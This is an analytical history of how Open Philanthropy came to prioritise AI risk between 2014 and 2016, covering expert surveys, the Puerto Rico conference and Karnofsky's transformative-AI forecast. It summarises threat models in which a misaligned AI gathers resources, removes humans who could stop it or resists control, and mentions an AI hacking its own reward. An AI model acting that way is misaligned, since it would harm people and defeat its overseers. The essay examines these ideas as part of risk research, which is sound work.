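He put biosecurity first because it combined a credible present danger with a more speculative future one. Natural pandemics, especially of flu, seemed the greatest current threat, and new biotechnology might create worse ones. The US government already spent billions of dollars on biosecurity, but the only American foundation Berger knew was working on it was the Skoll Global Threats Fund, whose involvement was fairly limited. Many people the staff interviewed said the country was poorly prepared and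 a new funder would find plenty to do.

Geoengineering came second. If climate change turned out much worse than expected, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might be a cheap, fast response. It might also be cheap enough for a small country to do alone, which could lead to conflict. The staff could identify about $10 million a year in research funding worldwide, most of it from governments. They knew of no foundation committed to the subject, although Bill Gates personally supported some of the work.

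Some people had argued that geoengineering research would weaken support for cutting emissions, but Berger thought this relatively unlikely. He wanted better information and better rules for geoengineering, whether these made countries more or less likely to use it. Corliss complained that anyone who divides climate change finely enough will find a part with no funding. Berger replied that none of the major climate funders worked on geoengineering or seemed inclined to.

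Berger put AI third, but he was not confident that it belonged above some of the risks he had left out. He thought machines might outperform people in nearly all intellectual work within decades, although nobody could forecast this with confidence. Progress in AI might bring unemployment, accidents, crime and extremely powerful autonomous agents. Of these, he thought only the agents could conceivably cause a global catastrophe. If GiveWell Labs took up AI, he expected it to spend less there than on biosecurity or geoengineering.

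### How far to trust the experts

Berger's doubts about AI came mainly from his reading of expert opinion. He believed most academic AI researchers saw no substantial risk in the rapid development of powerful agents, though they thought accidents and crime were worth preparing for. He was generally inclined to defer to the majority of experts, but he had not seen credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment that supported their lack of concern. He thought funding such an assessment could be valuable even if it showed that the researchers were right.

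Karnofsky took a different view in a note in the same post. He agreed that there were reasons, including expert opinion, to think little useful preparation was possible yet. But he thought the stakes were "large enough to justify work in this area" even if the work had a relatively low probability of making a difference. He wanted well-funded, full-time groups, with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, to think about how to prepare for major advances in AI, and as far as he knew, none existed. He was trying to learn whether researchers were inactive because they had good grounds for confidence, or whether useful work was possible and nobody was doing it. He guessed that useful work was possible.

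In an earlier list of catastrophic risks, which Open Philanthropy later republished, Karnofsky mentioned AI only alongside nuclear and biological weapons, as a technology that might make wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous. He called the odds of human extinction over the next hundred years or so "quite low". In 2012 he had rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a gift to the Singularity Institute. His 2014 note is consistent with that position if "relatively low" meant a few per cent rather than one in a billion, but he gave no figure.

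Beckstead questioned Berger's description of the experts. The Future of Humanity Institute had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and 29 had answered. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that AI would go from human-level to superintelligent, or far beyond human ability, within two years, and a 10% chance that superintelligent AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Beckstead multiplied the two figures to get 0.5%, which he regarded as a substantial risk. The product of two medians is only a rough guide to what a typical researcher believes, and it assumes that human-level AI already exists. Beckstead thought 0.5% was more likely to understate than overstate the risk implied by the answers.

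Berger gave more weight to a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had convened some years earlier. The panel had thought radical outcomes unlikely. He distrusted a survey with a 29% response rate, and he wasn't convinced by the argument that non-respondents held similar views. Beckstead replied that the panel's organisers might have been less worried than their colleagues, and that its members might have called a 5% or 10% chance low. Berger said he could believe that most experts would put the risk of catastrophe above 0.1%. But he thought people are often unwilling to give odds of 1,000 to 1 even against things they consider very unlikely, so he was unsure how informative such answers were.

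If those answers were accurate, AI was far more dangerous than asteroids, since a 0.1% risk is about a hundred times the chance that an undiscovered asteroid will cause a global catastrophe this century. A danger that researchers called small could therefore be one of the largest catastrophic risks on Berger's list. Berger and Beckstead agreed that there was better evidence for another claim, that AI researchers thought little could be done about the danger. Expert opinion was thus a stronger argument against AI's tractability than against its importance.

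Berger had already heard some explanations for the researchers' lack of interest. In February 2014 he and Jacob Steinhardt interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell said that some colleagues associated long-term risk with science fiction. Others took any talk of danger as an attack on their field, and most were busy with research that mattered sooner. He also said they had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

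None of these is a reason to think the risk is small. If Russell was right, Berger had less reason to defer to the majority. But Russell was describing the motives of people who disagreed with him, and he sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which wanted more research on the subject.

Russell also proposed that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two working out a technical framework, publish it with some results over the next few years, and then apply to government science agencies for money. He expected advanced AI to be much easier to police than engineered pathogens, because building it would take a lot of equipment and expertise, while almost anybody can splice genes in a simple laboratory. He distinguished AI agents, which make decisions, from AI that only checks whether statements are true, and thought people could limit most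 of the dangers of the latter by choosing whether to act on its answers. This resembles Karnofsky's 2012 argument for tool AI, but Russell thought such a system would still be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to hear what mainstream computer scientists thought of the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They paused their investigation when they learned that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded that year, was planning a conference on the subject. Howie Lempel and Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

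The conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and the three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Two other members, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had co-chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the event. In one session, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke about whether AI might set off an "intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky was on the panel that followed. The organisers kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission.

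The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter whose signatories called research on making AI systems robust and beneficial "both important and timely". They also said researchers could begin on concrete problems at once. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, including Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, the founders of DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI.

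Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Its staff concluded that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and believed that useful research could start now. This mattered most for tractability, because Berger had believed that AI researchers saw little to do. The letter was weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since a researcher who worried only about ordinary software accidents could have signed it. The signatories had also chosen to sign, so they were no more representative than the 29 people who answered the survey. Even so, it was harder after January 2015 to argue that leading AI researchers considered safety research pointless.

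On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk, one of its advisers, had given $10 million for research on the safe development of AI. The Future of Life Institute would award the money to applicants from anywhere in the world. Most would go to technical research on AI, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Musk's gift was about nine times the yearly budget of either the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

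### The ranking of March 2015

Open Philanthropy published a new ranking on GiveWell's blog in March 2015, with biosecurity first. Staff considered it the most threatening risk on their list, except possibly AI, and were fairly convinced that a donor could improve preparations. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa had drawn attention to biosecurity, but staff did not expect other funders to take up most of the promising opportunities soon.

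Biosecurity also led because Open Philanthropy wanted a full-time specialist for it more than for any other highly ranked risk. It wanted one because governments, international bodies, companies and non-profits all worked on biosecurity, and a funder had to weigh natural pandemics against threats from future technology. The ranking guided where to spend the next few months, and a cause could rank lower for reasons unrelated to the danger.

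AI shared second place with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that would reduce several risks at once. The staff thought the risks in this group seriously threatened civilisation over the next century and that useful, unfunded work was probably available. They saw no need yet for a full-time investigation, either because important questions were still open or because they knew of too few giving opportunities.

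In the spreadsheet that GiveWell published with the update, staff rated the overall level of risk "high" only for biosecurity and AI. The worst AI scenario was an extremely powerful agent with misaligned values, and they called its likelihood over the next 100 years "highly uncertain but plausible". They considered it somewhat more plausible that people would use very powerful AI to disrupt geopolitics. The worst biosecurity scenario was a synthetic pandemic, possibly designed to kill as many people as possible, which they judged "quite plausible".

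The spreadsheet combines tractability and crowdedness in one column, on a donor's opportunities to reduce each risk further. The table separates the two, using the staff's comments from June 2014 and March 2015.

| Risk | Priority, March 2015 | Importance: level of risk | Crowdedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Billions from the US government; little from foundations | Many known preparations, with gaps to fill |
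| AI | 2 | High | Unclear after Musk's gift | Promising research, but opportunities for donors "highly uncertain" |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | About $10 million a year worldwide | Promising, but few researchers or organisations to fund |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Little philanthropic money | Possible work on power grids; the need for it still under study |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Tens of millions a year from philanthropists | Few suitable opportunities left |
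| Large volcanic eruptions | 4 | Low | Very little funding | Few ideas beyond research and better prediction |

The staff gave geomagnetic storms the same priority as AI despite the much lower risk, because they could name specific measures, such as building spare transformers. The staff saw AI as one of the two gravest risks but could not say what a donor should fund.

The staff labelled some of the scenarios "somewhat conjunctive". When a reader asked what this meant, Karnofsky explained that such a scenario requires more than one fairly specific event to happen together. Each extra condition makes a scenario less likely, and he said the staff had little else to go on for the most uncertain risks. They applied the label to the worst scenarios for geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and climate change, each of which would require severe damage that then led to a war or similar upheaval.

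The staff did not apply this label to AI, though the misaligned agent scenario also depends on several conditions. Somebody must build an extremely powerful system, it must act as an agent with the wrong values, and people must fail to stop it. In 2012, Karnofsky had made much the same complaint about the Singularity Institute's scenario. The staff may have thought that these conditions were less specific than a war following a blackout, or that one would tend to lead to another, but the spreadsheet gives no reason for the difference.

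AI was also unusual because its worst outcome might be nearly as likely as its milder ones. Beckstead argued in a later GiveWell post, *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, that for almost every risk, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people is far more likely than extinction. He thought such a disaster could still ruin humanity's long-term prospects, because nobody fully understands what caused the progress of the last few centuries or whether it would resume. He allowed that advanced AI might be an exception to the pattern of extinction being much less likely. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser's argument that some people would probably survive a pandemic or a nuclear war in bunkers, whereas a superintelligent machine could seek out the survivors. Beckstead still considered deliberate misuse of AI arguably more likely than extinction, but he called this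 his most debatable example.

Musk's gift made it harder to judge how crowded the field of AI risk was. Geoengineering received about as much each year as Musk gave, and the staff described that as very little. But few people worked on AI risk, so the staff did not know whether good projects would remain unfunded once the Future of Life Institute had spent the money. They decided to monitor AI rather than look for a major grant immediately, and to stay in close contact with the Institute to see which proposals it funded and which gaps it left.

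## What did the 2015 shallow investigation of AI risk find?

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff returned to the question of what a donor could fund to reduce the risk from AI, which they had left open in March. They organised their report under the usual three questions. Open Philanthropy labelled it a shallow look at a new topic, although Karnofsky had been arguing about the subject since 2010 and the staff had interviewed three senior computer scientists in 2014: Stuart Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. But much of the work was informal conversation, and the staff wrote that they could not easily summarise their reasoning for some judgements.

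### Losing control of advanced agents

The staff thought it plausible that some time this century people would build systems able to do many or all of the cognitive tasks that humans do. They wrote most about a danger described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that a highly intelligent AI might reshape the world to suit a goal that leaves out what people value. Bostrom thought such a goal likely because it is much easier to program an AI to calculate the digits of pi, for example, than to promote human welfare. He also argued that almost any goal would give the AI a reason to gather resources and remove threats, so it might harm humans, who could threaten it and whose bodies are made of atoms it could use. Much of his argument resembled the case the Singularity Institute had made by 2012.

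In one of Bostrom's examples, a factory AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips. In another, an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, turns the solar system into a computer. The staff thought these particular events unlikely but used them to illustrate a general kind of failure. The AI does harm by very effectively pursuing the flawed goal its makers gave it, not by misunderstanding what they wanted.

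Russell had expressed this idea mathematically in an online debate that the staff quoted. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the result very bad. For example, a program whose only objective is to deliver parcels quickly may use a great deal of fuel.

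Open Philanthropy gave further reasons for taking the danger seriously. Humans dominate other species, probably because of their intelligence, and often harm them just by competing for resources. Humans also evolved from their hominid ancestors fairly quickly, so the gain in intelligence may have been small on an absolute scale, yet its effects were enormous. An AI modestly more intelligent than humans might therefore matter a great deal. The staff credited both arguments to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and admitted that they had not documented the factual claims behind them.

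Steinhardt gave other reasons. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because it has a few well-understood tasks, but an AI might act in almost any setting and might learn too fast for anyone to correct it by trial and error. He also argued that existing methods made it easy for an AI to acquire knowledge but hard for it to acquire values, because experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point to him in October 2013, using an example that Steinhardt found implausible. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had included this argument in its own case, though it had been one of the main points dividing MIRI from Open Philanthropy's advisers.

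### Weapons and social control

Governments might use AI to analyse mass surveillance data, and attackers might use it to take over cars and other internet-connected devices. An advanced system might also plan a country's military operations. If one country expected a rival to build such a system, the expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggested this might be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI, and one of the hardest to address.

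The staff thought these risks could be as important as losing control of an AI, but they had far less analysis to draw on because MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on them. They cited conversations with Amodei for most of this part, and he approved the wording of the paragraphs. They listed the relative size of the two dangers as a question for further study.

Two of the experts the staff consulted seemed to disagree about how hard it would be to control AI. Russell expected advanced AI to be easier to police than engineered pathogens, because it is harder to build. Steinhardt thought the spread of AI would be very difficult to control, because AI needs no special raw material and a small group could get computing power by hijacking other people's computers. One network of hijacked computers, or botnet, had included 30 million machines. Both may be right, since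 Russell was discussing who could build an advanced system, while Steinhardt was discussing who could obtain and use one. If so, a policy that limits the building of AI would do little about copies already in circulation, a problem the staff did not discuss.

They had not looked closely at unemployment or at the legal and moral status of AI systems.

### Reasons for doubt

The staff listed several ways in which the argument about loss of control might fail:

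- Nobody knew when an AI with such broad abilities would exist.
- Narrower systems, such as one that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might change the world so much that the risks would look quite different by then.
- Developers might build powerful tools before powerful agents, as Karnofsky had argued in 2012.
- Greater intelligence might bring limited benefits, though the staff thought this unlikely. A badly designed AI might also just hack itself and set its own reward to the maximum.
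- Progress past the human level might be slow. Chess programs took decades to go from rivalling the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everybody.

The staff concluded that extreme uncertainty, combined with plausibility and very large stakes, "favors preparing for potential risks". In 2011 Karnofsky had treated uncertainty as a reason to discount a claim. The two positions are compatible because uncertainty about a danger is different from uncertainty about whether a grant will help. It can be sensible to buy a fire extinguisher without knowing how likely a fire is, if the extinguisher works. The staff's conclusion therefore depended on whether early research would be useful, but they gave no probability for that or for the catastrophe.

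### The survey of AI researchers

For the timing of advanced AI, the staff relied on a survey that Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, had carried out in 2012 and 2013. Berger and Beckstead had already disagreed about the answers from the most-cited researchers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited about 550 people in four groups, and 170 answered.

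| Group | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
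| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The dates are medians. Open Philanthropy reported that many researchers saw a substantial probability of such machines in 10 to 40 years and many gave a 10% chance of them within ten years. It had not vetted these judgements and did not know how much weight to give the details.

The sample was poor. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and that the largest group had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom drew two of the groups from conferences they had organised or hosted, and their averages excluded anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90% date. But the groups' median dates for a 10% chance were only four years apart,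 so the figure that Open Philanthropy used most did not depend on the attendees of the conference on artificial general intelligence. Opinions about the consequences differed much more. Those attendees gave a chance of catastrophe three times as high as the most-cited authors did, so Open Philanthropy was right to use only the dates.

Later surveys have usually set a higher bar. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for example, required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that these surveys' median date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected a similar milestone in 2050, if it came before 2100.

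### Research a donor could fund

The Future of Life Institute had asked for computer science proposals on proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification has no unwanted consequences, preventing tampering, and keeping a running system under human control. It had also asked for research on legal liability, autonomous weapons and the labour market, and for proposals to run summer schools for students and set up centres to compare possible AI policies. Open Philanthropy's staff called this agenda very broad and open to several interpretations. MIRI's agenda was narrower and used more formal logic than most machine learning research.

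Amodei and Steinhardt highlighted five areas in which sustained progress might reduce the risk of accidents:

1. Algorithms that learn values and goals, so that programmers need not write them by hand. One approach was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out somebody's goals from their behaviour.
2. Better calibration, which means that a system can tell its reliable predictions from those that may be badly wrong.
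3. Decisions that humans can understand more easily.
4. Performance that holds up when the context changes.
5. Better user interfaces.

An ordinary machine learning researcher could begin on any of these problems in 2015 without accepting Bostrom's scenario or learning MIRI's mathematics. The choice of problems fitted Steinhardt and Amodei's view in 2013 that academics could start work once they had a plain description of the problem. It also made the work look less neglected, since companies want reliable products and might fund much of it. Steinhardt had made the same point in 2013 about systems that infer people's goals. The staff did not estimate how much of this research would happen without philanthropic funding.

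### Who else was working on it

The staff found five small organisations with an interest in the subject, besides Elon Musk's $10 million gift.

| Organisation | Purpose | Revenue or budget |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Mathematical research on making smarter-than-human AI beneficial | $1,237,557 in 2014 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Research on humanity's long-term future | About $1 million in 2013 |
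| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Study and reduction of risks of human extinction | New, no figure |
| Future of Life Institute, Boston | Volunteer-run research and outreach, then focused on human-level AI | New, no figure |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Stanford | Study of AI's effects on work and life over a century | New, no figure |

The two known figures total about $2.2 million a year, and the Oxford institute spent only part of its share on AI. MIRI had raised slightly more in 2013, but only because of a single gift of about $525,000. These sums support the staff's view that the field was neglected, at least before Musk's gift.

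### Could anyone make progress so early?

The case for tractability began with how few researchers worked on these problems full-time, and how few of those had much expertise in machine learning. But many machine learning researchers had called for more work on them, and the Future of Life Institute had received over 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. The staff and their two advisers also found it intuitively plausible that success on some of the research agendas would reduce the risk.

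The first observation is about neglectedness. The applications are better evidence, since they confirmed GiveWell's belief that projects often appear only after a funder shows commitment. But they showed only how many researchers wanted the money. For the last and most important step, estimating how much the projects would reduce the risk, Open Philanthropy had only the intuition of a few people.

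The staff themselves raised the main objection to early work on AI risk. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and other people might do the most important work once those risks were closer, making the early work redundant. In 2012, Karnofsky had made a similar complaint about the Singularity Institute's research.

Open Philanthropy gave several replies. Some risks might arrive sooner, as the survey's 10% estimates suggested. It might be important to have a mature research effort in place years before advanced AI, and building one takes a long time. Even if advanced AI were decades away, early funding could shape the field that eventually dealt with it. Some of the research would also help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

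The argument about building a field is the strongest of these. A theorem from 2015 may be useless by the time anybody builds a dangerous system, but researchers who have spent years on safety can move to new methods and train others. This answers Karnofsky's objection better than any claim about a particular line of research. Still, the staff took the argument from a conversation with Amodei and gave no example of a field where early donors had made this kind of difference.

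### Why regulation seemed premature

The staff thought the risks and policy options were too poorly understood for anyone to campaign for regulation yet. They also considered whether supporting the field might lead to unwarranted regulation, and guessed that it would make such regulation less likely. More careful study of policy should help governments regulate only where necessary. Governments might regulate AI even without this support, and would then do it better with more research to draw on. Technical research seemed especially unlikely to lead to regulation, because the public might see less need for rules if computer scientists appeared to be taking the risks seriously.

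The last argument is a doubtful reason to make the grants, because public pressure might fade while the danger remained if researchers only appeared to have the problem in hand. The staff asked whether their grants might lead to too much regulation too soon, but did not discuss the danger that regulation would be too weak and come too late. Their caution about particular rules was reasonable, since they could not say which systems would be dangerous or how to test them.

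### What the open letter could prove

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the most prominent researchers on neural networks, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The letter linked to a list of research priorities that included loss of control among many other subjects. That list quoted the AAAI panel that Berger had given weight to in 2014. The panel's members had also favoured more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems.

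The staff did not know how many signatories supported research on loss of control. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if the signatories did support it, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without any public disclaimer, which suggested that people well placed to examine the question were failing to do so. The staff also took this as a reason to "err on the side of being concerned".

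An argument that reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts needs care, but it is not necessarily a fallacy. The staff could have become less worried if prominent researchers had refused to sign, or had signed and explained why they thought loss of control was impossible. The problem with the second half of the argument is that if experts have not studied a danger, their lack of worry is less reassuring and the problem is more neglected, but neither fact is itself a reason to think the danger is large.

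The staff also overlooked a simple explanation, that a researcher could have considered the danger, thought it remote, and signed because the letter asked for AI that does what people want, which is sensible. Such a person had no reason to publish a disclaimer. Dietterich, who signed, later declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He declined years after signing, so this does not prove what he believed in 2015. But Open Philanthropy had interviewed him and Mitchell, another signatory, and could have asked them and others what they had meant.

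### The search for good critics

The staff wrote that they had tried fairly extensively to find sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks. They had approached senior computer scientists and attended the conference. They cited "The Myth of AI", a November 2014 debate on Edge.org, as representative of the arguments they had found, and judged those arguments largely unconvincing.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier opened the debate with *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He called the idea of machines taking over a religious story that hides the people the software depends on, such as translators who aren't paid when translation programs use their work. He also imagined cheap drones that could kill people, and argued that it would make little difference whether terrorists or an AI controlled them, so society should worry about the drones rather than the algorithm.

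Controlling dangerous equipment would help against both terrorists and AI, which fits the staff's own concern about weapons. But Bostrom worried about an agent that could find ways to cause harm that nobody had thought to control. Lanier replied only that no algorithm was yet good enough to run such drones, which addresses only when the danger might arise.

Eighteen people commented, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Russell, who defended the concern. Russell complained that many of the others were answering bad arguments about machines becoming conscious and evil. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) made a similar complaint and suggested that some participants had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*. The staff agreed with Russell, and they were probably right about the arguments themselves.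 But Edge's editor had asked for comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's talk or anything related to it. Short remarks by people who may not have read *Superintelligence* are a poor test of whether anyone has a good answer to it.

Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) noted that several prominent thinkers had challenged the story about AI that autumn, among them the philosopher John Searle, known for arguing that a computer can behave cleverly without understanding anything. That argument would not have reassured Russell, who was concerned about the quality of a machine's decisions, not its consciousness. In January 2015, nearly 200 people wrote essays for Edge on machines that think, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. The August report discusses neither Searle nor these essays. For other objections, it refers readers to a collection by Luke Muehlhauser,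 who by then worked for GiveWell.

Many sceptics may never have written their arguments down. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey and called it "a waste of time". People who think a question is misguided have little reason to spend months on a careful reply, so the shortage of good replies was weak evidence that none was possible. A rigorous assessment like the one Berger had proposed in June 2014 would have been a better test, but Open Philanthropy's 2015 report did not include one.

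## Why did AI become a major priority in 2016?

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated the probability that very capable AI would arrive by a particular date. The shallow investigation nine months earlier, in 2015, had given no such estimate. In a second post the same month, he used this estimate to explain why Open Philanthropy would devote more senior staff time to AI risk that year than to any of its other causes. He rated the cause as extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable.

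### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky started from the largest effect AI might have. In American policy, the staff had considered reforms worth the equivalent of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He also asked whether a cause could involve a change as great as any in history, comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which had permanently changed civilisation. He thought that AI could, but that most of the funder's other causes could not.

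He therefore defined **transformative AI**, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. A development in AI qualifies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists would have to do, without human help, to develop a technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a transition.
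- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes the main cause of such a transition.

Karnofsky used the detailed definition for his forecast. He thought anything that met it would quite likely meet the rough one too, though neither strictly implied the other. The part about jobs concerns only what AI can do, so AI could meet it before any employer had replaced a worker, whereas AI for surveillance or weapons counts only once it has changed the world.

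This category was broader than AGI or the high-level machine intelligence in Müller and Bostrom's survey. An AI that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments would be neither, yet it might speed up discovery as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Karnofsky included such systems because their risks might be different but still serious, and because AI in this category is more likely to arrive early if there are many ways to achieve it. He left aside whether any of these systems would be conscious.

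### At least 10% in 20 years

Karnofsky thought nobody could forecast transformative AI with confidence. He still estimated the chance of it arriving within 20 years, by 2036, as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of 10% or more, and highly confident it would produce one of 1% or more. Without this belief he would probably have kept AI as a focus area but given it less priority.

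Karnofsky discussed surveys first because he expected readers to look for them, although he gave them much less weight than his advisers' analysis. Some prominent researchers had said publicly that dangerous AI was very far off. Andrew Ng had compared working to prevent it to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky found this view plausible for certain kinds of AI, but he could not find a systematic argument for it, and he preferred surveys to brief remarks. He thought the most useful was Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI authors. The respondents' median date for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Both dates fell within the 20-year period he was considering, and he thought high-level machine intelligence would mostly be harder to build than transformative AI.

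Even so, he had serious doubts about the survey. The respondents had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Their predicted dates may have been too early, because people who answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, because they may have overlooked how fast the field was growing. Google, for example, had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and the backers of OpenAI, a new non-profit AI laboratory, had committed $1 billion.

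Trends in computing power helped even less. Luke Muehlhauser, by then on the funder's staff, had reviewed attempts to predict when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky concluded from the review that such computers might already exist. But a powerful enough computer still needs the right software, so he could infer little from this about when AI would have the relevant abilities.

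### Six researchers and a list of open problems

Karnofsky relied most on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah. He described them as close friends at the forefront of machine learning, early in their careers, and not a representative sample of the field. They discussed whether AI would advance through very many specialised insights or a few general ones. Reading scientific papers and choosing a good research question, for instance, might require completely different algorithms, or the brain might use a small set of algorithms for nearly everything, in which case a machine might do the same. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view.

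Recent progress had made the second view more plausible. Most of it came from deep learning, a general method that uses networks with many layers to fit very complex models to data. In a yearly image-recognition contest that allowed five guesses per picture, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On one standard speech-recognition test, the error rate fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep networks, and to 8% by 2015. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Another DeepMind system had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people do, without separate tuning for each game.

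Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, compiled these examples and left out some that had impressed the public more than researchers, including Watson's win on *Jeopardy!*. The examples show that deep learning had worked in several unrelated fields, but they are weaker evidence about tasks such as scientific research, where it had not yet come close to human performance.

Amodei, Steinhardt and Olah then worked with three other early-career researchers on a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and several of the problems might have the same solution. None clearly required many breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several steps that were bound to be slow. He thought one to three more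 breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI. The six researchers' combined estimates suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

This was the most important part of Karnofsky's case and the hardest for others to check. The researchers had not published the list, and Karnofsky said he could not expect readers to share his view without knowing the advisers as he did. He also accepted that the six might have missed many problems. Another difficulty is that researchers who give their time to such a speculative exercise probably find early arrival more plausible than their colleagues do.

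### False alarms

Karnofsky discounted AI researchers' forecasts somewhat to allow for their enthusiasm about their own field. Some people told him to discount the forecasts heavily because researchers had been wrong before, but he saw little reason in that history to discount them further. He agreed that researchers had overestimated progress during at least one period, before the mid-1970s, and thought there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed them at the time. But Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts suggested that researchers had been fairly cautious since then.

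Karnofsky answered the objection that such an extreme event needs extremely strong evidence by arguing that two comparable transitions had happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. He had also met very few people who considered transformative AI highly unlikely within the next few centuries. The survey's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 90% chance of arriving well within 200 years. A 90% chance spread evenly over 200 years comes to 9% for any 20-year period, though Karnofsky did not make this calculation.

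A later estimate for Open Philanthropy put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 8%, according to Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. It was based only on how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not succeeded. This crude method did not rely on the advisers, yet its figure is just below Karnofsky's own 10%. That makes his estimate look fairly modest, even to somebody who doubts the list of open problems.

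Karnofsky had rejected donations based on tiny, unsupported probabilities in 2011 and 2012, so he explained why this case was different. He had investigated it, and would have given a much lower figure if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more doubtful. He also thought he could tell a 10% chance from a 5% chance. He gave 5% or less to the idea that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a highly effective pill against many kinds of cancer.

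He was less convincing when he argued that nothing he had found would justify a figure below 10%. He had just written that there was "no solid basis" for any estimate, and finding no reason to go lower does not show that 10% is the minimum.

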